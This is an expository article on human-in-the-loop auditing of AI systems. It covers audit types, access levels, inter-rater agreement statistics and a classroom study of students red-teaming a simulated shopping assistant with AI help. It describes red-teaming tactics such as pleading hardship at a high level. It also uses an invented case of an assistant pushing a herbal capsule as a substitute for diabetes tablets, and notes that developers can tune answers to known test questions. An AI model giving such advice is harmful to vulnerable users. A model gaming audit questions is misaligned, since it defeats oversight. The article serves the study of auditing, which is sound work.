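# Human-in-the-loop auditing of AI systems and who should be trusted to perform it

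## What an AI audit is and what its human reviewers do

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the company that develops or runs it, against stated claims, rules or standards. It ends in a reported conclusion that other people can act on. Customers, insurers and regulators want such checks because the company knows far more about its product than they do and has an interest in a favourable answer. Investors want an outside accountant to look at a company's books for much the same reason. The field is young. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) traces it to a 2014 article on auditing algorithms, which predates the systems that now give auditors the most trouble, those that generate text, images or code on request.

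Software now does much of the work in an AI audit. It can write test questions in bulk, score the answers and draft a report. People still choose much of what to test, decide whether an answer could hurt someone, and sign the report. A person who must make or approve a judgement at some step of a partly automated process is usually called a "human in the loop".

In an invented case, a customer tells an online shop's chat assistant, which recommends products, that her mother can no longer afford her prescribed diabetes tablets, and asks whether a supplement could replace them. The assistant names a herbal capsule that the shop sells, says many customers use it to keep their blood sugar healthy, and ends with a line about talking to a doctor. An auditor has to decide whether that answer is a failure and, if so, how serious it is, and then defend the decision to the shop. The case is close to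 a real test question in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, for which Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) built a prototype for auditing shopping assistants and divided the work between people and software.

### Audits, evaluations, red teaming and certification

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, distinguishes three terms that people in the field use loosely. An evaluation measures or describes some property of a system or an organisation. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true. In an audit, which may include both, a qualified party examines evidence to assure others that information is accurate or that a company meets a standard. Someone who asks the shop's assistant 500 health questions and counts how many answers suggest dropping a medicine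 has done an evaluation. The count becomes audit evidence when an auditor compares it with a rule, such as the shop's published promise that its assistant never offers a substitute for a prescription, and reports whether the shop keeps that promise.

Researchers disagree about whether an audit must also be independent. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define an audit as independent but also discuss audits by a company's own staff. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) would call an internal review an "audit" only when the unit doing it has some real power and independence. He would call a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise.

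Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an attacker or a careless user might. Park and colleagues treat it as one form of auditing. It is perhaps better seen as a method auditors use, since a red team can stop once it has a list of failures, without having to judge whether the system meets a standard. Mökander and colleagues point out that certification may rest on an audit but also requires standards fixed in advance and institutions that protect the integrity of the process.

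That requirement is hard to meet for generative systems, because nobody can write a standard that covers most of the harms a general-purpose model might cause. Mökander and colleagues therefore distinguish compliance audits, which compare a system with a predefined benchmark, from risk audits, which start from open questions about how the system works and what could go wrong. They recommend risk audits for models and their developers, and compliance audits for finished products.

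### Internal, contracted and independent auditors

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) classifies auditors by their relationship to the auditee, the company whose system or practices are under audit. Internal auditors are the company's employees. They have extensive access and are well placed to get faults fixed, but their findings seldom become public. When Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, the story made headlines in 2018 partly because such news is rare. Contracted auditors are outsiders who work under an agreement with the company. Fully independent auditors have no contract with it. ProPublica's journalists worked independently when they showed that a commercial score for predicting reoffending wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

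In a Marketplace interview, *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, Costanza-Chock said that contracted auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, while the independent auditors who do publish have the least access to the system. Two audits of hiring software show how contracts can obscure an audit's independence or findings. The company pymetrics funded an audit of its own product, and several of its employees co-authored the resulting paper. When pymetrics advertised the work as a "third-party audit", researchers objected in an open letter. Critics accused its competitor HireVue of misrepresenting its auditor's findings and putting the full report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

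The label "third-party" is confusing because sources define it differently. Costanza-Chock and colleagues reserve it for auditors who have no contract with the audited company. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards body ISO, classes a customer's audit of its supplier as second-party, and certification and statutory audits as third-party. In this broader sense, a third-party audit is one by a body that neither built the system nor buys it, whoever pays. Most proposals for outside audits of AI developers use the term in the broader sense, so the label leaves open whether the auditor depends on the auditee for money or access. Developers describe a fairly modest role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists confirming the developer's evaluations or safety claims, adding methodological independence, and supplementing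 the company's expertise, in each case where the developer finds it appropriate.

### Auditing a model, an application or a company

The shop in the example probably rented its assistant's model from a developer, wrote instructions for it and connected it to a product catalogue. Mökander and colleagues therefore propose audits at three levels. A model audit tests the developer's model before others build on it, for instance on how well it performs and how it handles unexpected requests. An application audit examines whether the finished assistant's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the developer intended, and how the assistant affects its users. A governance audit covers the organisation, including who is responsible for what and how managers deal with known risks. Auditors can use findings from one level at the next. If a model audit finds that the model is weak on drug interactions, the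 application auditor can check whether the shop took account of that.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audits of leading developers routinely cover the whole company. They warn of "abstraction error", the mistake of judging the risk of the whole from a test of one component. A developer may use a dangerous model only in-house, and tests of its public products would not reveal it.

Each kind of audit needs a different depth of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the main types of access, which are given here with what each might add in the supplement case.

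| Access | What the auditor can use | What it could add in the supplement case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | The answer itself, and how often it recurs |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probabilities of possible words | How close the model came to a different answer |
| White-box | Weights and internal activity, with freedom to retrain the model | Whether slight retraining removes the model's caution about medicines |
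| Documents and staff | Instructions, training data, internal tests, minutes, interviews | Whether the shop told the assistant always to recommend a product, and whether an employee had objected |

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every audit needs at least black-box access. It yields evidence about the particular system under audit, and auditors can easily repeat their queries. Casper and colleagues agree that it is useful but think it is too limited for a rigorous audit. An outsider who sees only the system's answers cannot test the model separately from the filters around it, and a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Documents and interviews can provide evidence that querying the system cannot. Brundage and colleagues list board minutes, approval emails, user complaints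 and casual conversations with employees among the possible sources.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often had only black-box access and days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

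### The steps of an audit

In ISO's general description of auditing, auditors set the objectives, scope and criteria, collect and verify information, reach findings and conclusions, and then report and follow up. When they audit a generative system, they collect and verify information mainly by asking the system questions and judging its responses.

The auditor first sets the scope and criteria. For the shop, that means deciding whether to cover only health products or the whole catalogue, and stating the rule the assistant must obey. "Never presents a product as a replacement for a prescribed medicine" is easier to test than "Gives no harmful advice", which is too vague, though someone must still decide whether a closing line about doctors excuses an answer that otherwise breaks the rule. Software can collect the relevant laws and company policies, and Park and colleagues' prototype suggests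 types of customer, products and failures to look for. People still choose the standard, because it determines what counts as a fault.

The auditor next sends the system probes, each a single input or short conversation meant to test it. This step is well suited to automation, and some red-teaming systems write, send and adapt their attacks with hardly any human involvement. Park and colleagues keep the auditor more involved. Their software takes a customer, a product and a type of failure and suggests three probes, each with a reason and the name of a tactic. One tactic is to plead hardship, as the daughter in the example does. Another is to ask why a product would suit the customer without asking whether it would. The auditor may send a suggestion as it stands, rewrite it or ignore it. Experiments would have to test how these suggestions change what auditors find.

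Someone then has to read the responses. In the prototype, the auditor does this alone and decides after each reply whether to continue, change direction or stop. A good reader of the capsule answer would probably follow up with "So she can stop the tablets tonight?", because the reply would show whether the mention of a doctor meant anything. Large test runs leave no time for such reading, so a language model often scores the responses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, has published guidance on this. Its *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) defines automated evaluation as evaluation without direct human judgement on individual items. The network still wants evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that choosing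 to automate can tilt a test towards whatever a machine scores easily.

An auditor has to notice a possible failure before judging whether it is one, and a tired reader may miss a harmful claim in a single sentence of an otherwise sensible reply. Park and colleagues therefore have software scan the finished conversation, flag any suspicious turn and name the type of failure. The auditor then confirms or dismisses the flag. In the supplement case, the software might flag "keeps blood sugar healthy" as an implied medical claim. The auditor must decide whether the phrase is ordinary sales language or, coming straight after a question about replacing tablets, amounts to a yes.

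A confirmed failure needs a severity rating. One common method combines the likelihood of harm with how serious it would be. If few customers would act on the assistant's answer but one who did could end up in hospital, the rating depends on how much weight the auditor gives to rare, grave outcomes. Software can propose a rating and group hundreds of findings by product or tactic. Park and colleagues automate the grouping completely but let the company's own staff decide which findings call for action. Their system shows both verdicts when the auditor and the software disagree about an answer.

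The report presents these judgements in a form outsiders can use. A language model can draft it from the transcript and the confirmed findings, and the auditor then corrects the text, the labels and the verdict. Brundage and colleagues want reports to give the scope, the level of confidence, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and the conditions under which they hold. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry, adds that readers should be able to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. The auditee should usually get a chance to correct factual errors. For example, the shop may point out that the auditor tested last month's version, but it should have no say in whether the capsule answer counts as a failure.

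Finally, the auditor signs the conclusion. Under the ISO guidelines, a team leader takes responsibility for the individual audit, and laws differ on who may fill such a role. Software can prepare everything up to this point, but it cannot answer to a regulator or lose its professional standing over a false conclusion. The signed conclusion can also go out of date. If the shop switches to another model a week later, the conclusion describes an assistant the shop no longer uses. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire once their assumptions no longer hold.

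### Why generative systems strain human review

A chat assistant accepts anything a customer can type, so an auditor can't list its possible inputs, as is often possible with a conventional program. Park and colleagues use eight types of failure and twelve tactics, which gives up to 96 pairings for one product and one type of customer, before anyone varies the wording or adds a second message. No team of people can test that many pairings for every product in a catalogue. The work can also distress those who do it, since they must read harmful material and sometimes write it.

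Answers also vary from run to run, because these systems usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose that in 5% of runs, the shop's assistant tells the daughter that the capsule can replace the tablets. If the runs are independent, the chance of ten runs without this failure is 0.95 to the tenth power, about 60%. The auditor would need 59 runs of that one question for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Auditors must therefore choose between asking more questions and repeating each one more often, and a reviewer learns little from reading one good answer.

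Context is the hardest of these difficulties, because more computing power does not remove it. The capsule answer may be harmless to a healthy customer who is curious about herbs but seriously harm a diabetic who stops her treatment. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested this effect on answers from three leading models of the time to general questions about health and money. Another language model scored each answer twice on a seven-point safety scale, once for a generic user and once with a description of a particular user. The answers averaged about 5 ("safe") without the description, but the same answers fell to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. The researchers had not formally validated the scores against human ratings, so the two-point drop is a rough figure. A gap remained when they included up to five personal details in the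 question so that the model could adapt its advice. Scores fell for all three models and both subjects, which implies that a reviewer who sees only a question and an answer may lack the facts needed to judge whether the answer is safe.

An outsider who reads the finished report on the shop sees only the verdict, and has to trust the reviewer on two counts. The first is that the reviewer's judgement is reliable, meaning that another competent person shown the same answer about the capsule would have reached the same verdict, and that the verdict would have been right. The second is that the reviewer was free to report it, given who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could withhold access the next time.

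## How far human reviewers agree about harmful outputs

Researchers test how much a verdict depends on the reviewer by having several raters separately label or score the same outputs, for example as harmful or harmless. They then measure inter-rater agreement, which is how closely the raters' labels match. If an auditor reports that a shop's AI assistant failed 40 of 500 probes, a reader needs to know whether a colleague with the same transcripts would have counted 38 failures or 90.

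### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure is the percentage of outputs to which two raters give the same label, but it flatters them when most outputs are acceptable. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, had two people judge the quality of 60 responses from a company's marketing assistant. They agreed on 50 of the 60, or 83.3%. The published figures imply these counts:

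| | Reviewer B passed | Reviewer B failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A passed | 46 | 2 | 48 |
| Reviewer A failed | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 54 | 6 | 60 |

Someone who passes 48 outputs and someone who passes 54 will often agree even if neither has read a word. If they had handed out their verdicts at random, both would have passed a given output with probability 48/60 × 54/60 = 0.72, and both would have failed it with probability 12/60 × 6/60 = 0.02. They would therefore have agreed on about 74% of outputs by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

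κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. For the marketing assistant, kappa is (0.833 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.359. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when raters agree less often than chance. The table shows more plainly why an auditor might worry, since the reviewers agreed on only 4 of the 14 outputs that at least one of them failed.

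Krippendorff's alpha instead divides the disagreement among the raters by the disagreement expected if all their labels were shuffled at random among the outputs, then subtracts the result from 1. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also count a disagreement between "harmless" and "extremely harmful" as worse than one between neighbouring grades. By convention, researchers regard an alpha of 0.80 as good and hesitate to draw conclusions below 0.67 or 0.70.

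Both measures tend to fall when failures are rare. Suppose two reviewers read 100 outputs and disagree on ten, with each failing five that the other passes. If each fails 50 outputs in all, kappa is 0.80. If each fails only ten, kappa is 0.44, although they still agree on 90% of the outputs. The reviewers are no more careless in the second case, but they agree on only half of the failures each reports, compared with 90% in the first. A coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying counts.

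### What raters have agreed on

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had people attack its models and score their own success. Reviewers then scored a random sample of 1,000 attacks again, 500 on each of two models. The researchers found only "poor to fair agreement" on what counted as a successful attack.

Raters have since agreed much more closely on some material. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, sent 726 hostile prompts, half of them with images, to four models. Seventeen trained raters scored the 2,904 responses for harm on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had answered. Their alpha was about 0.80. Agreement was probably helped by the number of clear refusals and clear cases of compliance, since one model gave harmful answers to about 62% of the prompts and another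 to about 11%. Agreement was lower on the model that refused most. Van Doren and Ford attribute this to the refusals rather than to real disagreement about harm, which is consistent with how alpha falls when most responses get the same score.

Several groups have used mental-health clinicians to test the expectation that qualified experts agree more than other raters. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked psychiatrists to score chatbot replies to invented messages about conditions from ADHD to psychosis. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, used whole conversations between chatbots and simulated teenagers. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, did the same with simulated users at different levels of suicide risk. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical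 Judgment to Checkable Rules*, had clinicians mark which safety rules each user message triggered, rather than assess the replies.

| Study | Raters | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 360 replies, each scored on eight scales | Alpha 0.15 |
| Mock and colleagues | 10 clinicians, 3 per conversation | 30 conversations, 22 safety criteria | Alpha 0.55 |
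| Lyu and colleagues | 2 trainee clinical psychologists | 94 user messages, four safety rules | Kappa 0.50 to 0.88, depending on the rule |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians, 3 per conversation | 90 conversations, five aspects of safety | Alpha 0.77 |

The psychiatrists agreed least on a scale for how clearly a reply set out the limits of a chatbot, where alpha was −0.20. One of them gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in an interview that only an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, and not to a professional, earned a high mark. A colleague was satisfied if the reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that this colleague scored as a 4. The three also agreed less about replies on suicidal thoughts, where an error could do the most harm, than about replies on ADHD.

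Even the best result in the table includes serious disagreement. The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study were unanimous on 336 of 450 judgements. When two of them disagreed, the most common split, in 27.5% of cases, was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", the top and bottom of the scale.

### Why the results differ so much

Some of the spread comes from how precisely the researchers defined the task. VERA-MH is an automated test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. In an earlier trial described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 clinicians gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time. In a later validation study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians received training, then filled in a form with 30 defined items and got feedback as they went. Any two of them differed on about 17% of ratings. That is a large improvement, but the conversations and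 the raters had changed as well as the instructions.

The choice of raters also affects agreement. All six clinicians in the later study worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and may have shared its habits of practice. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialities and theoretical leanings, and gave them one 90-minute session to align their scoring, so a low alpha is less surprising from them. It is hard to say how much of the gap between the two studies comes from the raters and how much from the form.

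Reviewers find it easier to agree on some questions than others. Lyu and colleagues' two raters agreed on 93 of 94 messages about whether a rule against giving medication doses applied, but on only 76 about whether the user needed a referral. The question about doses is close to a question of fact, while the need for a referral depends on how distressed the user seems. A few more disagreements would have lowered the high kappa for medication considerably, because the rule applied to only about five messages.

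Red-teaming studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of probes that produce the failure the tester was looking for, but they often leave the criterion for success vague. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 such papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, while 23 gave none. To measure the consequences, they ran eight automated evaluators from this literature on identical outputs, so every difference in the results came from the evaluators. The evaluators included a search for refusal phrases, several safety classifiers, and language models with scoring instructions.

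In a study by Wan and colleagues, the success rate of one attack method on two models ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. All eight evaluators classed 918 of the 1,040 responses as failed attacks and ten as successful ones. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had counted as successes. OpenAI's moderation classifier matched the human labels on 92% of responses, but its kappa was 0.21 because it missed 35 of the 48 successes and flagged 45 other responses. The choice of evaluator could also reverse the comparison between models, since one classifier rated the older model as more vulnerable and another rated it as less vulnerable. The human labels came from a single annotator, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth.

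Some of these conflicts are about what counts as harm. When a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two classifiers flagged it for violence, while two other evaluators treated it as parody. Other conflicts are about which scores count as failures. For one set of scores from 1 to 5, the failure rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

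*Anecdoctoring* (2025) tested hostile prompts in several languages and places, with two human coders and a language model scoring each sample. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.962 for the US sample but 0.650 for the Indian one, because one coder there scored very conservatively. Lowering the cutoff from 4 to 3 raised the Indian figure to 0.985. The coders had apparently ranked the outputs similarly but applied different thresholds for harm. The cutoff that produces the most agreement may not be the one that best separates harmful answers from harmless ones.

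Raters may also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined a dataset in which 100 people had rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI on a scale from 0 to 100. When two requests had the same meaning in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it. The result rests on three pairs of requests, which the researchers themselves judged equivalent, and the raters scored requests rather than a model's answers. Still, the wording of a probe could easily influence an auditor who reads it before judging the reply.

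### What averaging can and cannot repair

When raters disagree, an auditor can average their scores. The benefit depends on the reliability of a single rater, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs. If that share is r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

Rₖ = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Across all of Jafari and colleagues' scales, r was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies. For the average of three psychiatrists' scores, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.807 / 1.538, or 0.525, which matches the figure the researchers obtained. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take nine psychiatrists, and reaching 0.90 would take 25.

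The formula assumes that each rater's errors are independent of the others'. We can model a rater's score as the true value, plus a bias that all the raters share, plus that rater's own error. Averaging the scores of k raters divides the variance of their own errors by k but does not reduce the shared bias. A shared bias can even inflate r. If every reviewer overlooks implied medical claims, they will all score the same answers too leniently, and this shared mistake will raise the formula's estimate of their reliability.

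In *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues at Google had 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups rate 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. After removing 19 raters for careless work, they still had 104 ratings per conversation, whereas most projects use three to five. Yet the majority disagreed with Google's safety experts on 34% of conversations. The experts saw a danger that the majority did not in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%.

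Random error can hardly explain such a lopsided result with 104 raters. Another hundred similar raters would probably not change it, and the size of a panel cannot show whether the crowd or the experts are right. The crowd may have missed real dangers, or the experts may have applied stricter company rules. The experts' label could also be wrong, since one expert proposed it and a pool of five checked it.

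### Agreement is not accuracy

High agreement between reviewers can be misleading. *JailMeter* (2026) presents a way to score jailbreaks, which are attacks that try to get a model past its safeguards. Three annotators labelled 100 items, and their agreement, measured with the version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.86. *JailMeter* presents this as confirmation that its criterion is objective and its labels reliable. The result is evidence that different people can apply the criterion consistently, but not that the criterion identifies harmful answers.

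Reviewers can agree almost perfectly when they apply a badly chosen rule. Suppose the auditor of the online shop decides that a health answer passes if it mentions a doctor. Two reviewers applying that rule would rarely disagree, but both would pass the answer that offered a herbal capsule to a diabetic, because it ended with a line about talking to a doctor.

Raters can also agree because they lack the same knowledge. Wan and colleagues' annotator could tell whether code would work but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false, and might accept a plausible invention. A second annotator with the same gap would have accepted it too. Two reviewers who see the same AI suggestion may also agree because they both follow it. Checking accuracy requires comparing the verdicts with something outside the panel, such as a drug reference, a test of the code, or a fault the experimenters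 planted.

### Error to reduce or difference to report

Researchers differ on how to treat the remaining disagreement between raters. Some think each output has a correct label that raters sometimes miss, so better instructions and training, and more raters, should reduce disagreement. Others think raters may have good reasons to weigh the same risks differently, which a single label hides. Aroyo and colleagues take the second view and call the differences between their raters diversity, not bias. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue from interviews with 22 practitioners that testers construct "harmfulness" through their choice of prompts, categories and measures.

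There is good evidence that some disagreement is error. Someone who rates the same request 100 and then 0 is not expressing a stable value. Such errors do not always cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters also tended to see less harm, and that removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Other disagreements come from gaps in the rules. While marking messages, the clinicians in Lyu and colleagues' study came across four questions that the rules did not answer, which one clinician then settled in writing.

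Some disagreements persist after careful preparation, which suggests that reviewers really do differ. Mock and colleagues refined their criteria with clinicians over 11 rounds and held two sessions to align the scoring, but disagreements remained, including one about how far a chatbot should probe for danger when its questions might introduce new worries. More precise wording alone would not resolve that clinical trade-off, although the study's alpha of 0.55 is harder to interpret because many criteria did not apply to a given conversation. Jafari and colleagues describe their psychiatrists' conflict over a chatbot's limits as irreducible. That seems too strong, because a rule could specify whether every reply must identify itself as coming from an AI, and the psychiatrists could probably apply it the same way even if they still disagreed about whether it was a good rule.

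Whoever writes the criteria for an audit can therefore make raters consistent by deciding a question of values in advance, which takes that decision away from the people who read the answers. To help separate error from differences in judgement, auditors can have raters rate some outputs twice, clarify the criterion where raters disagree, and then have them rate the outputs again. A rater who gives the same output two different ratings has probably made an error. If raters still disagree once the criterion is clear, they more likely differ in judgement, though one side may lack relevant knowledge.

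If disagreement between reviewers is error, auditors should report the criterion, the cutoff, how many people read each output, how those people were trained and how they resolved conflicts. They should give the raw counts as well as kappa or alpha, using a sample of the audit's own outputs. Agreement figures from another system may not apply. In Jafari and colleagues' study, for example, psychiatrists using the scale for a chatbot's limits differed more over GPT-5's replies than over any other model's.

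If the difference is real, auditors also need to report who the raters were, how they split and what reasons they gave. For the capsule answer, they might report that three of five reviewers found a failure and that the other two thought the line about a doctor was enough. An audit still has to reach a conclusion, and a company could use any split vote to dismiss an unwelcome finding. Auditors can address this by choosing the deciding standard beforehand and then showing how the result changes under another. Lyu and colleagues did something similar when they recalculated their results using the second clinician's labels instead of the agreed ones. No figure changed by more than 9.8 percentage points, and none of their conclusions reversed.

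## Experiments with auditors who use AI assistance

Raters in agreement studies usually see only the output they are judging. Working auditors increasingly also see an AI's assessment of that output, and often a probe and a draft report written by software. This help lets one person test more, but it can also cause automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. An auditor with this bias confirms false alarms and overlooks failures that the software did not flag. Experimenters can study these effects by comparing people's work with and without the help, or by giving people suggestions that the experimenters know are wrong.

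### Early tools

AdaTest (2022) used a language model to propose tests similar to those a user had collected on a topic. The user kept the good ones, and the model drew on the larger collection for its next proposals. In AdaTest++ (2023), Rastogi and colleagues let users ask for particular tests in their own words, so they could test their theories about why a model was failing.

Amirizaniani, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMAuditor*, objected that users of these tools still had to review every result and needed expertise to form good theories. They moved the human check to an earlier step, in which a small model rewrites a question in several ways. People check that the versions keep the original meaning and differ enough from one another, and revise the model's instructions until they do. Software can then produce versions in bulk and put them to the model under audit, whose answers should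 be consistent. The reviewers struggled to agree when rating relevance on a seven-point scale, so the researchers cut it to three grades. The method saves a lot of reading, but a model that gives the same false answer to every version of a question would still pass.

### How HAAC divides the work

Park and colleagues call the workflow behind their shopping-assistant prototype Human-Agent Audit Collaboration, or HAAC. It assigns each activity to one of three modes. In an automated step, software does the work and nobody reviews each output. In an augmented step, software proposes something and a person decides. In a reserved step, a person works without AI help.

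| Activity | Mode | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing probes | Augmented | Software suggests probes, and the auditor uses, edits or ignores them |
| Reading replies and deciding what to ask next | Reserved | The auditor works alone |
| Identifying failures | Augmented | Software flags and grades them, and the auditor confirms or dismisses each flag |
| Writing the report | Augmented | Software drafts it, and the auditor edits and submits it |
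| Combining many reports | Automated | Software groups them |
| Deciding which findings matter | Reserved | The company's staff work alone |

The researchers based this division on earlier studies of audits by ordinary users, such as WeAudit, and on 15 consultations with three industry practitioners. They acknowledge that other divisions are possible. In principle, a person still decides every time whether the assistant has failed, but does so with a suggested answer already on the screen.

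### What changed when 71 students had AI help

In February 2026, 71 students in a course at a US university audited a simulated shopping assistant in class. Most had never done any red teaming. Each spent 12 minutes looking for failures with AI help and 12 minutes without it, in an otherwise identical interface. About half had the help first. The researchers compared each student's results with and without help (a within-subjects design), so differences in talent between students cannot explain the results.

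| Measure | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Average attack success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful probes, all students together | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Students with at least one success | 9 | 32 |
| Attack tactics tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories tried per student | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of failure tried per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Probes with a High or Critical severity rating | 35 (14%) | 133 (43%) |
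| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The average success rate more than tripled, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.00045). Thirty students did better with the help, six did worse, and the other 35, almost half the class, had no success in either condition. The help may still have been useful to those 35, because students sent only about four probes each in the assisted session. At the average success rate of 16.5% per probe, a student would find nothing in four probes about half the time.

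The help also widened each student's search. The median number of students who tried a given tactic rose from 10 to 21.5. As a group, though, the students had already covered every tactic and type of failure without AI, so its suggestions would probably add more to an audit by one or two people than to one by a large crowd.

Thirty-three students sent only suggested probes, 21 sent only their own, and 17 mixed the two. Many found the suggestions most useful when they had no idea where to start. Six said the suggestions had steered their later attempts, and one of them wondered whether seeing examples early "might have constrained my thought process". Suggested probes succeeded 19.1% of the time and students' own probes 12.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

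### How the study decided what counted as a success

Park and colleagues counted an attack as a success if the student concluded in writing that it had worked. They had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, extract each student's conclusion from their written reflection and final report, and instructed it not to judge the shopping assistant's reply. No independent judge checked whether the assistant had really failed.

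In the assisted condition, software wrote much of that text. The drafting software received the flagging software's verdict and wrote a report, and students submitted 150 of 160 drafts unchanged. The conclusion that the study attributes to a student may therefore be a sentence that one model wrote and another interpreted. The record doesn't show whether students read the unedited drafts closely and found them accurate or just clicked through. One student admitted putting less effort into the AI-assisted reports: "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

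The flagging software reported a failure on 275 of the 310 assisted turns, each consisting of one probe and its reply, but only 51 turns counted as successful attacks. At least 224 of the flagged turns (81%) therefore did not count as successes. Park and colleagues do not explain the difference between the number of flagged turns and the number of successful attacks.

The students' other entries do not fit the reassuring explanation that they simply dismissed four flags out of five. On 264 of the 275 flagged turns (96%), the student entered the same category of failure as the software. The study counted only 51 successes in all, so at least 213 of these matches were for attacks it did not count as successful. Students also rated 133 assisted turns High or Critical, so at least 82 of those ratings went to attacks that did not count as successes.

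Students probably applied these labels even when they hadn't confirmed a failure. They chose which types of failure to target before sending a probe, and may have entered the type they were aiming for. Some may also have left the software's label unchanged. But even without AI help, they gave 35 High or Critical ratings and recorded only 11 successes. The counts may not refer to the same things, since there were 310 assisted turns but only 160 reports in sessions with the drafting software.

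Because the students saw the software's answer before giving their own, the 96% match is weak evidence that people and software agreed about failures. It shows that students rarely entered a different category from the one on the screen, and it is not comparable with figures such as kappa from raters who work separately.

If the 51 successes are correct, at most 19% of the software's flags pointed to a real failure, which fits one student's complaint that it "wanted to over report". If the flags are correct, the success rate leaves out most of the failures. Someone would have to reread the conversations to find out which is more accurate.

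The same problem affects the main result. AI help may have produced better attacks, or it may have made students more willing to call a reply a failure. Even the probes that students wrote themselves succeeded more often with AI help (12.9%) than without it (4.4%). Park and colleagues propose that students learned from the suggestions they saw. But students also saw the software's flags and drafts when they judged those probes, which could have raised the success rate even if the probes were no better.

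The rise in severity ratings is equally hard to interpret. On flagged turns, students' ratings matched the software's risk level 81% of the time, so the software may have uncovered worse failures or merely led students to use its scale. Because students received all the forms of help at once, the experiment can't separate their effects. Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing which condition produced them.

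### What practitioners wanted from the results

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who worked on AI evaluation or compliance, all at or with the same e-commerce platform. In sessions of about an hour, each tried an attack or two, read some of the students' records and explored a dashboard that combined those records. The practitioners used a later version of the tool than the students had, extended to handle longer conversations.

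The four practitioners had different priorities, so a single ranking of findings would not have served them all. One looked first at the most common failures, and another at the most severe. A compliance lead wanted to see privacy and fairness failures, which her department would escalate even if they were rare. A research scientist asked who the testers were and what the broad label "safety" covered.

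They also wanted to test the auditing software itself. They asked when its attack tactics had last been updated, and one worried that its suggestions would "converge upon averages" and miss unusual failures. Another said the job had changed: "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." They wanted to be able to replay a successful attack after a fix to see whether the fix had worked.

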